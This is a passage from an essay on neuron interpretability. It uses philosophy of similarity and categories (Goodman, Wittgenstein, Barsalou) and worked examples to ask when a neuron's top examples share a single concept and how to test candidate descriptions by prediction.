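The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the importance of a property too changeable to support firm distinctions. *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), the French translation of his essay from the early 1970s, gives the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the owners care about where they are going. Which bags are alike depends on who is comparing them and why. People who judge a neuron's examples are usually in the bystander's position, and may not be able to see which properties of the examples affect the rest of the network.

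Goodman also shows that comparing examples in pairs can fail to show whether the whole set has anything in common. He imagines three discs, each half one colour and half another, such that any two share a colour but no colour appears on all three. The table adds a second, invented set for comparison.

| Set | Discs | Colour shared by each pair | Colour shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's | Red-blue, blue-yellow, yellow-red | Yes | None |
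| Invented | Red-blue, red-yellow, red-green | Yes | Red |

Suppose an embedding has one number per colour, 1 if the disc has that colour and 0 if not. The cosine similarity is then 0.5 for every pair in both sets, so both have a clarity of 0.5. Any other score that depends only on similarities between pairs, such as the two-group polysemanticity score in SemanticLens, must also be the same for both. No such score could reveal that only one set has a common colour. (A determined judge might say that Goodman's discs each have two of the three primary colours, which is a perfectly good shared property.)

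### Categories with no common feature

Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that the members of a category need a common feature. His best-known example is games. Many involve competition, luck or skill, but he found no feature that all of them share, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. If he was right, we would fail to find one property shared by all the games a neuron responds to, even though everyone knows the word "game".

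Psychologists measure this "family resemblance" as a member's average similarity to the other members of its category, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Among mammals, dogs have a higher family resemblance than dolphins, and people consider dogs more typical. The clarity score described earlier is the same quantity averaged over a neuron's top examples, so it works best for neurons that respond to ordinary categories, such as birds or furniture.

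Some categories have little family resemblance. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, such as children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These belong to one category because of a person's goal, even though the dog has much more in common with a wolf, which isn't in the category, than with the stereo.

People treat such categories much like ordinary ones once they know the goal. Barsalou gave participants a short description of a situation and six items, and asked them to pick out the members of a category and rank how well each item fitted. The categories included "things that could fall on your head" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". Some members were clearly better examples than others, as with ordinary categories such as birds. But the links in memory from a member to its category were much weaker than for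 common categories. Someone who saw the child, the dog, the stereo and the blanket without being told about a fire would probably call them unrelated, and a judge looking at a neuron's top examples is likewise not told what might connect them.

In categories such as "foods to eat on a diet", the best examples are those closest to an ideal, in this case having no calories, and they needn't resemble the other members. If a neuron worked this way, the inputs nearest the ideal would activate it most, and those inputs could look very different from one another.

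The obvious candidate for a language model's goal is predicting the next token. Inputs that should be followed by the same word form a useful category for that goal, even if they have little else in common. For example, the Llama neuron that adds "John" does so for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, and "places where the word John is useful" describes both cases.

This kind of description can be empty, though. Every neuron adds some direction to the model's internal state, so "inputs for which this neuron's direction is useful" would fit any neuron. The description of the "John" neuron avoids this because it includes what the direction does, which anyone can check against new text.

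### Descriptions with "or" in them

In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas proposed describing neurons by combining simple concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A program searches for the combination that best matches the inputs on which the neuron is active. These combinations can describe a neuron much more exactly than a single label can, but OR makes it too easy to get a good fit. For example, if ten pictures activate a neuron, a list of those ten pictures joined by OR fits perfectly without explaining what they have in common.

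The length of a list is also a poor measure of how many meanings a neuron has, because it depends on the available labels, as with the neuron for town names. Similarly, the number of groups depends on where a researcher cuts a tree of examples. The list "cat or car" may mean that the neuron has two meanings or, if Cammarata is right about 4e:55, that the program had no label for a V-shaped outline.

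One possible criterion is to charge for length as well as for mistakes:

$$\text{cost}=\text{concepts in the description}+\text{wrong predictions}$$

Suppose a dataset has one picture each of a cat, a dog, a horse, a cow, a teapot, a kite and a tulip. The vocabulary is those seven names plus "mammal", and descriptions can combine them only with OR. Neuron P fires on the four mammals, and neuron Q fires on the cat, the teapot, the kite and the tulip.

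| Neuron | Description | Concepts | Wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Mammal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | Cat or dog or horse or cow | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | Cat or teapot or kite or tulip | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | Cat | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | Mammal | 1 | 6 | 7 |

P has a description with a penalty of 1, while every description allowed for Q has a penalty of at least 4. By this criterion P is the more coherent neuron, which matches common sense. The criterion also removes the advantage of long lists here, because each added item increases the penalty by as much as correcting a mistake reduces it. With 100 pictures of each kind, the full list for Q would correct many more mistakes than it has items, but its penalty would still be four times that of "mammal" for P.

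But the number of concepts needed to describe a group depends on the vocabulary. If NOT is allowed as well as OR, Q needs two concepts instead of four, because "cat or not mammal" fits it exactly. A language could also have no word for mammals but have a word, "blick", for anything that is a cat, a teapot, a kite or a tulip. In that language, with OR alone, Q would need one concept and P would need four. No real language is likely to contain "blick", but real vocabularies do differ. Persian, for example, has one word, *taarof*, for an etiquette of polite offers and refusals that English can describe only in a phrase.

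Goodman's invented colour "grue" shows that whether examples seem to share one concept can depend on the vocabulary a person starts with. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Grue seems artificial to an English speaker, but "green" would seem artificial to someone who had grown up with grue and bleen, since it would mean grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. *Goodman's Aesthetics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that speakers of the two vocabularies would even disagree about whether an emerald that stays green has changed. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

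Information theory offers a partial answer. A speaker can always add a missing word by defining it, so the lengths of a description in two vocabularies can differ by no more than the length of the definitions needed. This doesn't help much with one neuron. Defining "blick" takes four concepts and using it takes one more, for a total of five, while the plain list takes only four. But if ten neurons all respond to blicks, ten separate lists take 40 concepts, while one definition and ten uses take 14.

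So a new word is worth having if it shortens the descriptions of many neurons. This seems a better test than asking whether a judge already knows the concept. But it requires surveying many neurons, and researchers usually look at one neuron at a time when deciding whether its examples are mixed. They also still have to choose a vocabulary for the definitions, although that choice matters less as the number of neurons grows.

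### Concepts people do not have yet

A neuron's concept can be one that people don't already have. The best evidence is the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, because Olah and colleagues learned the detectors' concept from the network.

Some ordinary concepts might look strange to someone who had no use for them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of food. Apples, salmon and bread come from different natural categories, but people's need to eat brings them together. People use the category every day, so it has a word and seems obvious.

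Scientific concepts can be harder to spot. Suppose a direction in a network tracks the entropy of a gas, and the judge has never studied thermodynamics. The judge sees the activation rise both when the gas gets hotter and when two gases mix at a constant temperature, and calls the direction polysemantic. Both "heating or mixing" and "entropy" fit these observations, but "entropy" also predicts how large each response should be and what will happen in a case that involves neither heating nor mixing.

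| Event | Rise in entropy (joules per kelvin) | Prediction from "heating or mixing" |
|---|---|---|
| A mole of helium goes from 300 K to 600 K in a sealed container | 8.6 | Rises |
| A mole of helium mixes with a mole of argon from a container of equal size | 11.5 | Rises |
| A mole of helium expands into an empty container of equal size | 5.8 | No change |

If activation along the direction also rises when helium expands into an empty container, by about half as much as it does for mixing, "entropy" is clearly the better description. The judge could discover this pattern from the activations alone and might even work out the concept from it.

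John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people will have to coin new words to understand AI. The entropy case shows that a new word can be better than a list of old ones because it can lead to correct predictions that the list doesn't.

Networks may also work well without neurons that match human categories. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe earlier experiments in which they trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond more to some classes than to others. The classifiers worked largely without such neurons, and reducing this selectivity sometimes improved their performance. A neuron that doesn't match a class like "tabby cat" may therefore do something useful that the class labels don't capture.

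Even so, some mixed sets probably don't share a concept, as suggested by the earlier superposition examples, in which unrelated phrases activate the same neuron. The claim that a neuron has one meaning nobody has thought of yet can't be proven wrong until someone says more about what that meaning is.

### When the concept is too loose

The opposite danger is to accept a concept so broad that it fits every neuron's examples. "Someone carries out a procedure" covered both the recipes and the court rulings in the invented example at the start, and "a thing that people photograph" would cover almost any set of pictures. Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers can see their own biases in visualisations, as in a Rorschach test. They want researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses.

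For a neuron's description, this means predicting activations on new inputs. Suppose the top examples all show cats or dogs. The four descriptions below fit them equally well, but make different predictions about other animals:

| Description | Horse | Hamster | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | No | No | No |
| Household pet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mammal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Living thing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

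Testing the neuron on three well-chosen kinds of picture is enough to distinguish all four candidate concepts. If the neuron does not activate on horses, "mammal" is wrong, however natural the category is. How broad or narrow the concept should be is therefore partly a question of fact.

Broad concepts fail this test because they predict activations that don't happen. Suppose a collection of 10,000 pictures includes 100 cats, 100 dogs, 800 other mammals and 3,000 other living things. If the neuron fires on all the cats and dogs and nothing else, "living thing" covers every firing, but only 5% of the pictures that fit it activate the neuron. For "mammal", the figure is 20%.

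How well a description scores depends a good deal on the test pictures. Dravid and colleagues checked their judge by showing it ten new pictures, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones from the lower half of the activation range. GPT-5.4 classified 79% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so its answers evidently reflected something about the neurons. But random pictures, like random text, rarely show that a description is too broad. If the five random pictures reflected the rest of the invented collection, "mammal" would score about 96% and "living thing" about 81%, whereas pictures of horses and hamsters would make the test much harder.

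Leavitt and Morcos think a strong hypothesis about a neuron should predict when it fires, what removing it does, and how large that effect is. If the cat-and-dog neuron matters for recognising those animals, removing it should make the network worse at recognising them, especially in the pictures that activate the neuron more. If it contributes to recognising mammals in general, removing it should also make the network worse at recognising horses.

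Prediction also offers a way to decide which properties should count in a comparison. Quine (1969) thought people expect the next emerald to be green and not grue because green emeralds are more similar, even if that similarity is subjective. Goodman suggests that successful prediction may instead set the standard for what counts as similar. On that view, "mammal" deserves more weight than "blick" because it has proved useful for prediction, and a concept that people learn from a network could gain weight in the same way.

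Goodman also said that regularities "are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere". A description in the style of grue, such as "cats and dogs until next March, and teapots after that", will pass every test run before March. No finite set of tests can rule out all such descriptions, so researchers also need some preference for simple ones, and which descriptions count as simple again depends on vocabulary. This is a small worry in practice because nobody proposes such descriptions. A more realistic risk is that a researcher adds another "or" each time a prediction fails, which can be prevented by settling on the description before the test.

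Suppose "cat or dog" passes every test and the other three descriptions fail. Judges who accept those results could still disagree about whether cats and dogs make one concept, much as Cammarata and Nanda disagree about what counts as a single meaning.
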